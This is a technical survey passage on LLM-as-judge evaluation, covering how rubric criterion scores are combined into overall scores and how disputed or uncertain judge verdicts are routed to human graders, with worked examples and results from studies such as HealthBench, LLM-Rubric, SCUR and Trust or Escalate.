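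Some developers accept an output only if every judge passes it, a rule that *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies to database code written by AI. If three judges each wrongly pass 10% of bad outputs, the rule lets through only 0.1% of them when the judges' errors are independent, but 10% when they all miss the same ones. The rule can also reject more good outputs than a single judge would. If three judges each wrongly fail 10% of good outputs and their errors are independent, together they reject 27%.

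Unanimity is hardest to interpret on criteria that answers rarely fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and all the judges miss the same 20 and pass every safe answer. Then 970 answers get a unanimous pass and 98% of those passes are correct, but the panel has missed 40% of the unsafe answers. Only people checking a sample of the unanimous passes would find the missed answers.

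## Turning criterion scores into one overall score

Many evaluations end in a single number or a pass/fail decision, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the criterion scores. Depending on the rule, a disagreement between judges can be hidden by the overall result or can determine it.

Suppose two judges score the same answer from 1 to 5. Judge A gives it 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone. Judge B gives it 2 for accuracy and 5 for tone.

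| Rule | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on tone | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy must be at least 3 | Pass | Fail |

If accuracy has weight $w$ and tone has weight $1-w$, the difference between the two totals is

$$w(5-2) + (1-w)(2-5) = 6w - 3$$

This is zero only when $w$ is 0.5, so only equal weights hide the disagreement completely.

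Hiding disagreements does little harm if the goal is only to rank systems over many questions. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, score three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 yes/no criteria. The judges' kappa on single criteria was only 0.53, but they ranked the three systems in the same order. However, Claude gave OpenAI's system 0.62 and Gemini gave it 0.77, so if the pass mark had been 0.70, the system would have failed with Claude as the judge and passed with Gemini.

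### Fixed weights

The simplest rule multiplies each criterion's score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Equal weights treat minor criteria as just as important as essential ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. With yes/no criteria, an essential criterion outweighs all the others combined only if it carries more than half of the total weight.

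If criteria are weighted unequally, someone has to choose the weights. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, the weights of 129 criteria range from 0.08% for the file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. The weights are calculated with a fixed formula, but the developers chose its constants using their judgment.

A criterion's effect on the total depends on both its weight and how far apart the judge scores good and bad answers. Suppose a judge's accuracy scores average 4.8 for accurate answers and 4.2 for inaccurate ones, while its tone scores average 4.5 for answers with good tone and 1.5 for those with bad tone. With equal weights, good tone raises the total five times as much as accuracy does. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two averages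 the criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$. The criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, $w_k\Delta_k$. In the paper's data, the gains of the judge Mistral-7B had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. With equal weights, a criterion one standard deviation above the mean therefore had about 2.5 times the influence of one that far below it.

Rescaling the scores to equalize the gains made the rankings worse, even though Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to do it. The share of answer groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Capping extreme scores worked better, with 77.2% of groups ranked entirely correctly. Reducing each score to pass or fail lowered the share to 31.4%, largely because it created many ties.

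Fan and colleagues also tested the benchmark's official importance weights. In four of ten comparisons, this share was lower with those weights than with equal weights. They conclude that importance weights are unreliable. But their test can't show that the official weights are wrong, because they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer satisfied. That definition treats every criterion as equally important, whereas the official weights are meant to count some criteria more than others.

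Weights matter less when the criterion scores move together. If two criteria have equal spread and a correlation of 0.79, totals with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correlate at 0.98 with equally weighted totals. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at 0.86. A strong halo effect can therefore make the weights look unimportant. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts the same, and found little benefit. With one judge, a more elaborate weighting scheme improved accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, and with another, the original scheme was best. But the original scheme already gave each criterion an importance from 1 to 5, so these results don't show that equal weights would do as well.

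### HealthBench's weighted points

HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the rule. A program adds the points of every criterion that the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of all the positive points:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}$$

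It then raises any result below 0 to 0.

In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient who is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

- The answer tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences (+10).
- It fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- It mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
- It recommends factor replacement with a specific dose (+8).

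The AI assistant's answer mentioned fluids but didn't tell the user to call for help or give a dose. Its total is −3 out of 25, or −0.12, which becomes 0. If another judge read a phrase near the start as advice to call for help, the total would be 17 and the score 0.68. The difference is large because the first two criteria both depend on that advice.

A penalty doesn't guarantee a low score. On a longer rubric with 50 positive points, an answer could omit the emergency call, earn the other 40 positive points, lose 10 to the penalty, and still score 0.60.

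Evaluators also differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores for single conversations and limits only the overall average. If two conversations score −0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.4 under the first method and 0.1 under the second. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), which uses a similar points rule for research answers, also keeps negative scores. HealthBench results are comparable only if the evaluators handled negative scores the same way.

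### Minimum requirements

A minimum requirement is a set score that an answer must reach on a critical criterion, so that good scores on other criteria can't make up for a serious failure. An example is the rule that fails German students' answers if the student didn't engage seriously with the task.

When a criterion has a minimum score, a small disagreement can change the outcome. If the minimum for accuracy is 3, judges who give 3 and 2 reach opposite verdicts, while judges who give 3 and 5 both pass the answer. Severity also matters more, because a judge that always scores one point too low fails every answer that deserves exactly a 3, so it is especially important to calibrate the judge near the minimum.

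Each extra minimum score adds a chance of rejecting a good answer, just as each extra judge does when every judge on a panel must pass it. Minimums therefore make sense only for criteria where a failure would make an answer unacceptable on its own. The remaining criteria can be weighted to rank the answers that pass.

### Asking the judge for an overall score

Developers can also ask the judge for an overall score and let it decide how to weigh the criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a judge's overall verdict follows its own criterion scores. Their judges compared two answers to each question from the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. In a single call, each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that type of question, and gave an overall verdict.

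Feuer and colleagues then used regression to predict the overall verdicts from the five criterion scores. The table shows the share of variance in the verdicts that the criterion scores explained.

| Judge | Explained by its criterion scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
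| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

Curved relationships and interactions between criteria accounted for only 2 to 4 percentage points of these totals. Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric.

Some of the unexplained variance could come from the instruction to adapt the weights to the question. Suppose a judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, gives tone the rest, and calculates every total correctly. If the two criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, a single regression over all the questions explains only 74% of the variance, the same as for GPT-4o-mini. The effect would be smaller for correlated criteria, and it is unlikely to explain the results for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

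*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses the same measure to estimate a judge's hidden bias, so its estimate could also count sensible changes in weights as bias. The tested judges are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But when the rubric is meant to determine the result, calculating the total with a formula is safer because everyone can then see the weights.

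### LLM-Rubric: learning how each person combines criteria

Another option is to learn the combination from people's overall ratings. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents an early version of this approach for conversations in which an AI system answers questions about Microsoft's cloud service. The rubric has eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and one about overall user satisfaction, which graders score from 1 to 4.

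The method works as follows:

1. An LLM judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each of the nine questions in a separate call. The program records the probability of every possible answer instead of a single score.
2. All these probabilities, $x$, go into a small neural network. The network has parameters $W$ that all human graders share and adjustments $W^a$ for each grader $a$. Its first layer computes

$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; x]\big)$$

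   where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the added 1 allows for a constant.
3. A second layer works in the same way. The network then outputs the probability that grader $a$ would give each possible score on each question.
4. Training first teaches the network to predict the graders' answers to all nine questions, then focuses on overall satisfaction.
5. For a new conversation, the predicted score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

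The grader-specific adjustments let the network account for one person rarely giving a 4, or another caring more about citations. Hashemi and colleagues trained it on 741 sets of scores from 24 graders for 250 simulated conversations, then tested it on 223 real conversations, each scored by the person who had taken part. The table shows how well several methods predicted overall satisfaction.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with human scores |
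|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0.82 | – |
| Judge's direct overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Direct overall score, calibrated to each grader | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric without grader-specific parameters | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Network given the person's own criterion scores | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The judge's direct overall score had a larger error than always predicting the average. Adding the other criteria and modelling individual graders both improved accuracy. The last row suggests that the judge's criterion scores limited accuracy more than the way the network combined them did.

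The errors look too low given the correlations. On the simulated conversations, LLM-Rubric had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. Always predicting the average gave an error of 0.82, so a correlation of 0.40 should mean an error of at least 0.75 if both figures cover the same scores. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlations within each grader's scores and then averaged them. In that case, much of the drop in error could come from learning how generous each grader is. The correlation is the safer guide to how well the method ranks conversations, and a correlation of 0.35 is still weak.

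### Later tests of learned weights

In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared LLM-Rubric with several alternatives on 69 online retail writing tasks, such as product descriptions and customer service replies. Their rubric has 37 criteria, and each task uses a different selection of them. They learned the weights from retail workers' choices between two answers, which are often easier to collect than overall ratings.

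For each pair $p$, let $\Delta_p$ be the list of differences between the preferred answer's criterion scores and the other answer's. The method chooses weights $w$, none of them negative, to minimize

$$\sum_p \max(0,\; 1 - w^\top\Delta_p)^2 + \lambda\,\|w - w_0\|^2$$

The first term penalizes weights that don't put the preferred answer clearly ahead. The second keeps the weights close to $w_0$, the weights learned from a broader set of tasks. This helps when a task has few examples. The method first learns weights for all tasks, then adjusts them for each category and finally for each task.

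The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher score on questions left out of training.

| Method | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| AutoMetrics | 74.1% |
| MetaMetrics | 75.6% |
| Judges' direct overall scores | 78.5% |
| HD-Eval | 82.4% |
| Equal weights | 82.5% |
| LLM-Rubric | 86.3% |
| EcomWriteBench | 89.0% |

Three of the five learned methods did no better than equal weights, so learning the combination isn't always worth the effort. EcomWriteBench's advantage over LLM-Rubric may be partly due to how they were compared. Liang and colleagues kept only pairs on which all the annotators preferred the same answer, which removed most of the differences between annotators that LLM-Rubric is designed to model. They also had to adapt LLM-Rubric to learn from choices instead of ratings.

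Learned weights transferred only partly to new tasks. On tasks left out of training, weights learned from all the other tasks raised agreement from 82.6% to 84.6%. When preferences for the task itself were available, task-specific weights reached 89.0%, compared with 85.2% for one set shared by all tasks. The criterion that counted most was style for user reviews and format for food delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display.

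### Combining judges first or criteria first

With several judges, developers can combine the judges' scores on each criterion and then combine the criteria, or calculate each judge's total and then combine the totals. If both steps are averages, every judge uses the same weights and no scores are missing, the order makes no difference:

$$\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_j x_{jk}\right) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j\left(\sum_k w_k x_{jk}\right)$$

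Here $x_{jk}$ is judge $j$'s score on criterion $k$, and $J$ is the number of judges. Liang and colleagues average across judges before adding up the criteria, but the reverse order would give the same totals.

Votes and minimum requirements can make the order matter. Suppose an answer must pass both accuracy and safety:

| | Accuracy | Safety | Judge's overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
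| Judge 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Judge 3 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the judges vote on each criterion, the answer passes both and is accepted, but if they vote on the overall result, it fails by two to one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

HealthBench's treatment of negative scores has a similar effect. If the two judges of the hemophilia answer give it −0.12 and 0.68, averaging their points first gives 0.28. Raising the negative score to 0 before averaging gives 0.34. Missing scores can also change the result. Suppose one judge gives accuracy 5 and tone 2, while another can't assess accuracy and gives tone 4. With the criteria weighted equally, averaging across judges first gives 4.0, and averaging across criteria first gives 3.75.

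The better order depends on why the judges disagree. If their differences are mostly random errors, combining their scores on each criterion first removes some noise before any minimum applies. This order, which Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric uses, also keeps a panel score for each criterion. If the judges have different priorities, combining the criteria first preserves each judge's overall view. Hashemi and colleagues predict each trusted human judge's overall score, then average the predictions. They note that lawyers searching for relevant documents might prefer the highest predicted score to the average, so that they review any document that at least one expert would consider relevant.

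### Whose priorities the weights reflect

No agreement statistic can determine the right weights. In the example at the start of this section, equal weights produce perfect agreement between A and B even though they disagree on both criteria. Putting all the weight on an easy criterion such as formatting would also raise agreement, but it would make the score useless for someone who cares about accuracy.

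Asking people how they would weight the criteria helps, but someone still has to decide whose priorities count. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) asked thesis supervisors how much weight they give each criterion, measured how much their answers differed, and compared their average weights with an AI grading system's defaults. Such a survey can show whether the defaults match the supervisors' priorities. Replacing the defaults with the supervisors' average is still a choice, because it gives every supervisor an equal say and leaves out students and employers.

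Learned weights involve the same choice, because they reflect the preferences of whoever provided the ratings. Hashemi and colleagues trained their system to predict user satisfaction but advise against making satisfaction the goal of development. A user may be pleased with an answer that contains false information or harms someone else.

Developers can check how much their choice of weights matters by recalculating the results with other reasonable weights. The exact weights matter little if the same system always wins, but if the winner changes, readers need to see the criterion scores and the weights as well as the total.

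## Sending disputed scores to human graders

When LLM judges disagree about an answer, a developer can ask a person to score it. In *selective review*, LLM judges score everything, a program estimates how likely each score is to be wrong, and people rescore the ones most likely to be wrong. The program assesses each criterion on each item separately, because an answer can be easy to judge on tone but hard to judge on accuracy.

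*Coverage* is the share of cases decided automatically. Suppose a judge is wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases, and people rescore the 300 with the highest estimated risk of error, which contain 100 of the errors. Coverage is then 70%, and the error rate among the automatic scores falls from 15% to about 7%. If the risk estimates were no better than chance, those 300 cases would contain about 45 errors and the rate would stay at 15%.

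Developers should calibrate the judges before comparing their scores. Otherwise, a judge that always scores one point lower than the others makes every case look disputed.

### Signals from a single judge

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to estimate whether a judge's verdict is right: the share of five runs that gave the majority verdict, the probability the judge assigned to its verdict, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 that the judge wrote beside its verdict. The judges were seven open-weight models that applied yes/no criteria to students' science answers from three datasets.

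The table shows the range across the three datasets for the four larger models. AUC is the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the signal is useless. The last column is the highest coverage that keeps errors to at most 10% of the automatic verdicts.

| Signal | AUC | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.54–0.56 | 0–0.4% |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.66 | 0–20% |
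| Self-reported confidence | 0.61–0.64 | 4–31% |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend self-reported confidence, mainly because it came closest to the judges' actual accuracy. For choosing which verdicts to send to human graders, it matters more that a signal ranks wrong verdicts as riskier than correct ones, and token probability did that about as well as self-reported confidence. All three signals were weak, and none would have let these judges decide even a third of the cases at a 10% error rate.

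Repeated runs did worst because they rarely differed. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, yet the majority verdict was wrong 22% to 31% of the time, depending on the dataset and model size. At least one verdict in nine was therefore unanimous but wrong, even if the majority was wrong in every split vote.

### A fitted model of risk

Using several judges provides more information. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong, without any human labels. Their method, SCUR, covers choices between two options, A and B. It uses the probability $p_{ijc}$ that judge $j$ assigns to A on item $i$ under condition $c$. In some conditions, the options appear in the opposite order or the rubric is stricter. The model is

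$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $q_i$ is how strongly the panel prefers A, $a_j$ is how closely judge $j$ follows the panel, and $b_j$ is that judge's general leaning towards A. Changing the conditions shifts all judges by $\delta_c$ and judge $j$ by a further $\kappa_{jc}$. The rest is random variation, $\epsilon_{ijc}$.

The model predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses. SCUR then calculates three signals:

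- **Ambiguity** is high when the average predicted probability is close to one half.
- **Mismatch** is high when a judge's actual probability differs from the prediction, or when the judge is itself unsure.
- **Sensitivity** is high when changing the order or the rubric moves the predicted probabilities a lot.

Each signal becomes a percentile, $z$, relative to other items. The risk score is

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\big]^{1/3}$$

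where $U$, $C$ and $S$ stand for the three signals in the order above. Percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, for example, give a risk of 0.794. This is a ranking, not a 79% chance of error.

The next table shows Ba and colleagues' results, averaged over five benchmarks. The majority verdict was wrong 26.9% of the time on these benchmarks. The last column gives the error rate on the least risky half of the items.

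| Signal | AUC | Error in the least risky half |
|---|---|---|
| Split in the judges' votes | 0.629 | 19.7% |
| Average uncertainty of single judges | 0.632 | 20.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.653 | 18.0% |
| Uncertainty of the panel's average probability | 0.673 | 17.4% |
| SCUR | 0.702 | 14.7% |

Two of the benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items. On the three larger ones, SCUR's AUC was just 0.004 to 0.022 higher than that of the panel's average probability, which is much easier to compute. A developer with access to token probabilities could reasonably start with the average probability.

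SCUR is more useful when the judges agree. On items where at least 80% of the judges chose the same option, SCUR had the highest AUC on all five benchmarks. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose A, but the human label was B. The unanimous vote gave no sign of a possible error, but the item had one of the highest sensitivity scores in the dataset, so SCUR rated it 0.967.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

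A ranking tells a developer which cases to review first, but not where to stop. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the stopping point so that the error rate comes with a guarantee. The developer picks the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, $\delta$. The procedure uses a calibration set with human labels:

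1. Start with a very strict confidence threshold $\lambda$ and count the verdicts that meet it, $n$, and how many of those disagree with the human label, $k$.
2. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given those counts. This is the largest $R$ for which a binomial variable with $n$ trials and probability $R$ has at least a $\delta$ chance of being $k$ or lower.
3. If $R$ is at most $\alpha$, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

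With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold satisfies

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.10. With 5 disagreements in 100 accepted verdicts, $R$ is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 7 disagreements, $R$ is about 11.5% and the threshold fails, although the observed rate is only 7%.

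Low error limits require many human labels. Even if the judge never disagrees with people, it takes 22 accepted verdicts to support a 10% limit and 230 to support a 1% limit, which someone might want for a safety criterion.

Jung and colleagues measure a judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times, each time with a different set of examples of human choices, and averaging the probabilities. They start with the cheapest judge, Mistral 7B. If its confidence is too low, they send the comparison to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if confidence is still too low. Comparisons that none of the three can settle remain undecided and can go to a person.

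They tested this on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement, using 1,000 random choices of 500 calibration items.

| Method | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accept if confidence is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 63.2% | 91.0% |

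Using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment almost never worked. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate worked only about half the time, because it didn't allow for chance variation. The full method raised agreement from about 78% to 86%, but left 37% of the comparisons to human graders.

The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts on average, so the judge can still be much worse on one topic or type of answer. It also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. In one test, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time even though the calibration and test items came from different AI systems.

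*Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE* (2026), a later method that limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, both deal with choices between two answers. A yes/no rubric criterion also has two possible verdicts, so the same procedure should work with a calibration set for that criterion. Longer scales are harder to handle. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement when a judge spreads its probability over many options. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which gives uncertain cases a second automatic evaluation before abstaining, leaves graded and subjective scores to future work.

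### Withholding uncertain rubric scores

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest form of selective review on science answers. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer ten times, and the system withheld the grade if too few runs agreed. The grades were either correct/incorrect or one of five categories, such as "partially correct" and "irrelevant".

| Labels | Agreement required | Coverage | Accuracy |
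|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, the stricter rule withheld another 13% of the grades, and these contained 27% of the errors. With five labels, it withheld another 42% of the grades but caught only 49% of the errors, while withholding the same number at random would have caught 42%. The remaining grades were still wrong more than a third of the time, so a developer would have paid for a lot of human grading and gained little.

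Selective review did better in a study of an introductory programming course. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, call their method SURE. They used 46 students' answers to 130 questions, scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It works as follows:

1. An LLM scores each answer 20 times.
2. The most frequent score becomes the provisional score, and its share of the 20 runs is the certainty.
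3. If certainty is below 0.7, the answer goes to a person.

Korthals and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. They simulated human regrading by replacing each uncertain score with one picked at random from the scores that four people had already given the answer. The reference score was the one those four people gave most often.

SURE would have reduced human grading time by 40% to 90%, depending on the model and assignment. Pooling the scores of three small models gave the most consistent results, and 70% to 90% of students' grades fell within the human graders' range. Shuffling the rubric, assigning strict or lenient personas, or translating the prompt to vary the runs didn't improve accuracy.

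On the first assignment, gpt-4.1-nano put 7% of students' grades within the target range when it scored each answer once. With SURE, that share rose to 61%, and the largest error fell from 1.9 to 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. But every model's scores remained slightly too low on average. If a model is consistently too strict about an answer, all 20 runs agree, so no human reviews the score.

The simulation probably makes SURE look somewhat better than it is. The replacement scores came from the same people whose scores defined the reference, and the estimated time savings are accurate only if a difficult answer takes no longer to grade when it appears among other difficult answers. The results also depend on the model. In a later test, Korthals and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores might not need human review at all on this material.

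### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, in which LLM evaluators send analysts mostly false alarms. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, has 21 evaluators that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use, it confirmed only 6% of them.

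The company therefore started using panels of up to five runs of the same judge with the same rubric, and it flags an output only if every run fails it. A panel stops as soon as one run passes the output, so most outputs need only one call. Outputs with split verdicts go on a separate, lower-priority list instead of straight to people, which makes sense because the analysts' time is scarce.

Rohlfs and colleagues also changed some of the judge models and rewrote many rubrics to require clear, serious failures. They tested all the changes together on 2,482 synthetic cases:

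| | Flags | Real failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 + 3,978 false alarms | 24 | 0.6% |
| After | 43 + 45 false alarms | 43 | 48.9% |

Rohlfs and colleagues think most of the improvement came from the new rubrics. Panels alone don't explain it. When three evaluators went from one run to three with the same rubric, flags fell by about 40%, compared with 98% overall, and five of the final evaluators use only a single run. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new ones.

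Requiring every run to fail can hide real problems. If a judge catches a failure in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. To check for this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The new evaluators caught all of them, while the old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the type of failure.

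This test is useful for checking whether the panel catches obvious failures, but it is weak evidence of how many failures the panel misses. The team kept an example only if people and several LLM judges agreed that it was a failure, which removed the cases that judges tend to miss. The team also used these examples to choose the final settings. With only 12 examples, a perfect result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the set doesn't measure performance on moderate or borderline failures, and that the panel rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations.

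The opposite rule, flagging an output if any run fails it, catches more faults but can still miss many. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that review the actions of AI agents, tried this rule with three runs. For one type of fault, the judge caught only 36% of cases, because most of its misses recurred in every run.

### What exam boards do

Exam boards faced these problems long before LLMs. Typically, senior examiners agree on scores for a set of sample answers, including some near the boundaries between scores. New graders study these examples, then score others and compare their results with the agreed scores. Those who are too far off get more training or don't grade. During live grading, boards often mix in answers with known scores to detect graders who have become stricter or more lenient.

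Exam boards may have two people grade each important essay without seeing each other's scores. If the scores are close, the board averages them. If they differ by more than a set amount, a third grader, usually a more senior one, scores the essay. Boards differ in how they then set the final score. Suppose the first two scores are 2 and 5 and the third is 4. The final score is 4 if the third grader decides alone, and 4.5 if the board averages the two closest scores. A developer who sends disputed scores to human graders also needs to choose this rule in advance.

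Most of this applies directly to people who score AI outputs. Training them on the same examples is especially important when they settle disputes, because an untrained grader may just add another interpretation of the rubric. This training might have helped the Thai bar examiners, who started grading without discussing how to treat a missing citation.

Human graders should score a disputed answer before seeing the judges' scores, as with an anchor set. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose this for an AI that coaches dental hygiene students. They also propose comparing the judges' agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, but they haven't done the expert grading yet.

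LLM judges can receive the same sample answers, but usually need them in every prompt because a training session wouldn't carry over. The third grader is harder to replace with a model. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three LLM judges classify each case independently, and if they disagree on any label, GPT-6 Astra decides. This is cheap and always produces a decision, but the fourth model may share the other judges' mistakes, and it doesn't review cases on which the first three agree.

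Some disputes arise because more than one score is acceptable. Jung and colleagues found 82% agreement between people on the comparisons the researchers' method left undecided, and 90% on those it accepted. Sending such a case to one person just replaces the judges' disagreement with that person's preference. Two or three graders can show whether the answer is hard to judge or the criterion can be read in more than one way.

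### Checking the cases on which judges agree

Reviewing only the scores that judges disagree on can miss errors, because judges with correlated errors can agree on a wrong score. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong, and no threshold on the vote would have flagged those items for human review.

Because judges can agree on a wrong score, it helps to have people also score a random sample of the agreed cases. Suppose judges agree on 800 of 1,000 cases, and people review all 200 disputed ones plus 100 of the agreed ones. If they find 6 errors among those 100, about 48 of the 800 agreed scores are probably wrong. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 18 to 101, so a larger sample may be worthwhile.

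The random sample is also necessary for measuring the judges' overall accuracy. Suppose the panel was wrong on 80 of the 200 disputed cases. Simply pooling all 300 reviewed cases gives an error rate of 86/300, or 29%. But each sampled case stands for eight agreed ones, so the correct estimate is

$$\frac{80 + 8 \times 6}{1000} = 12.8\%$$

A developer who calibrates the judges on the reviewed cases needs the same weights.

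Detecting rare failures requires larger samples. In the earlier example, 20 of the 970 answers that unanimously passed on safety were unsafe. A random sample of 100 of those answers would contain about two unsafe ones, with an 11% chance of containing none. If a sample of 300 turns up no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a set of 100,000 could still contain hundreds of unsafe answers.

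Developers can look for more of these failures by reviewing unanimous cases that seem risky for another reason, such as a verdict that changes when the answers swap places. They should keep those cases separate from the random sample, or the estimated error rate will be too high.
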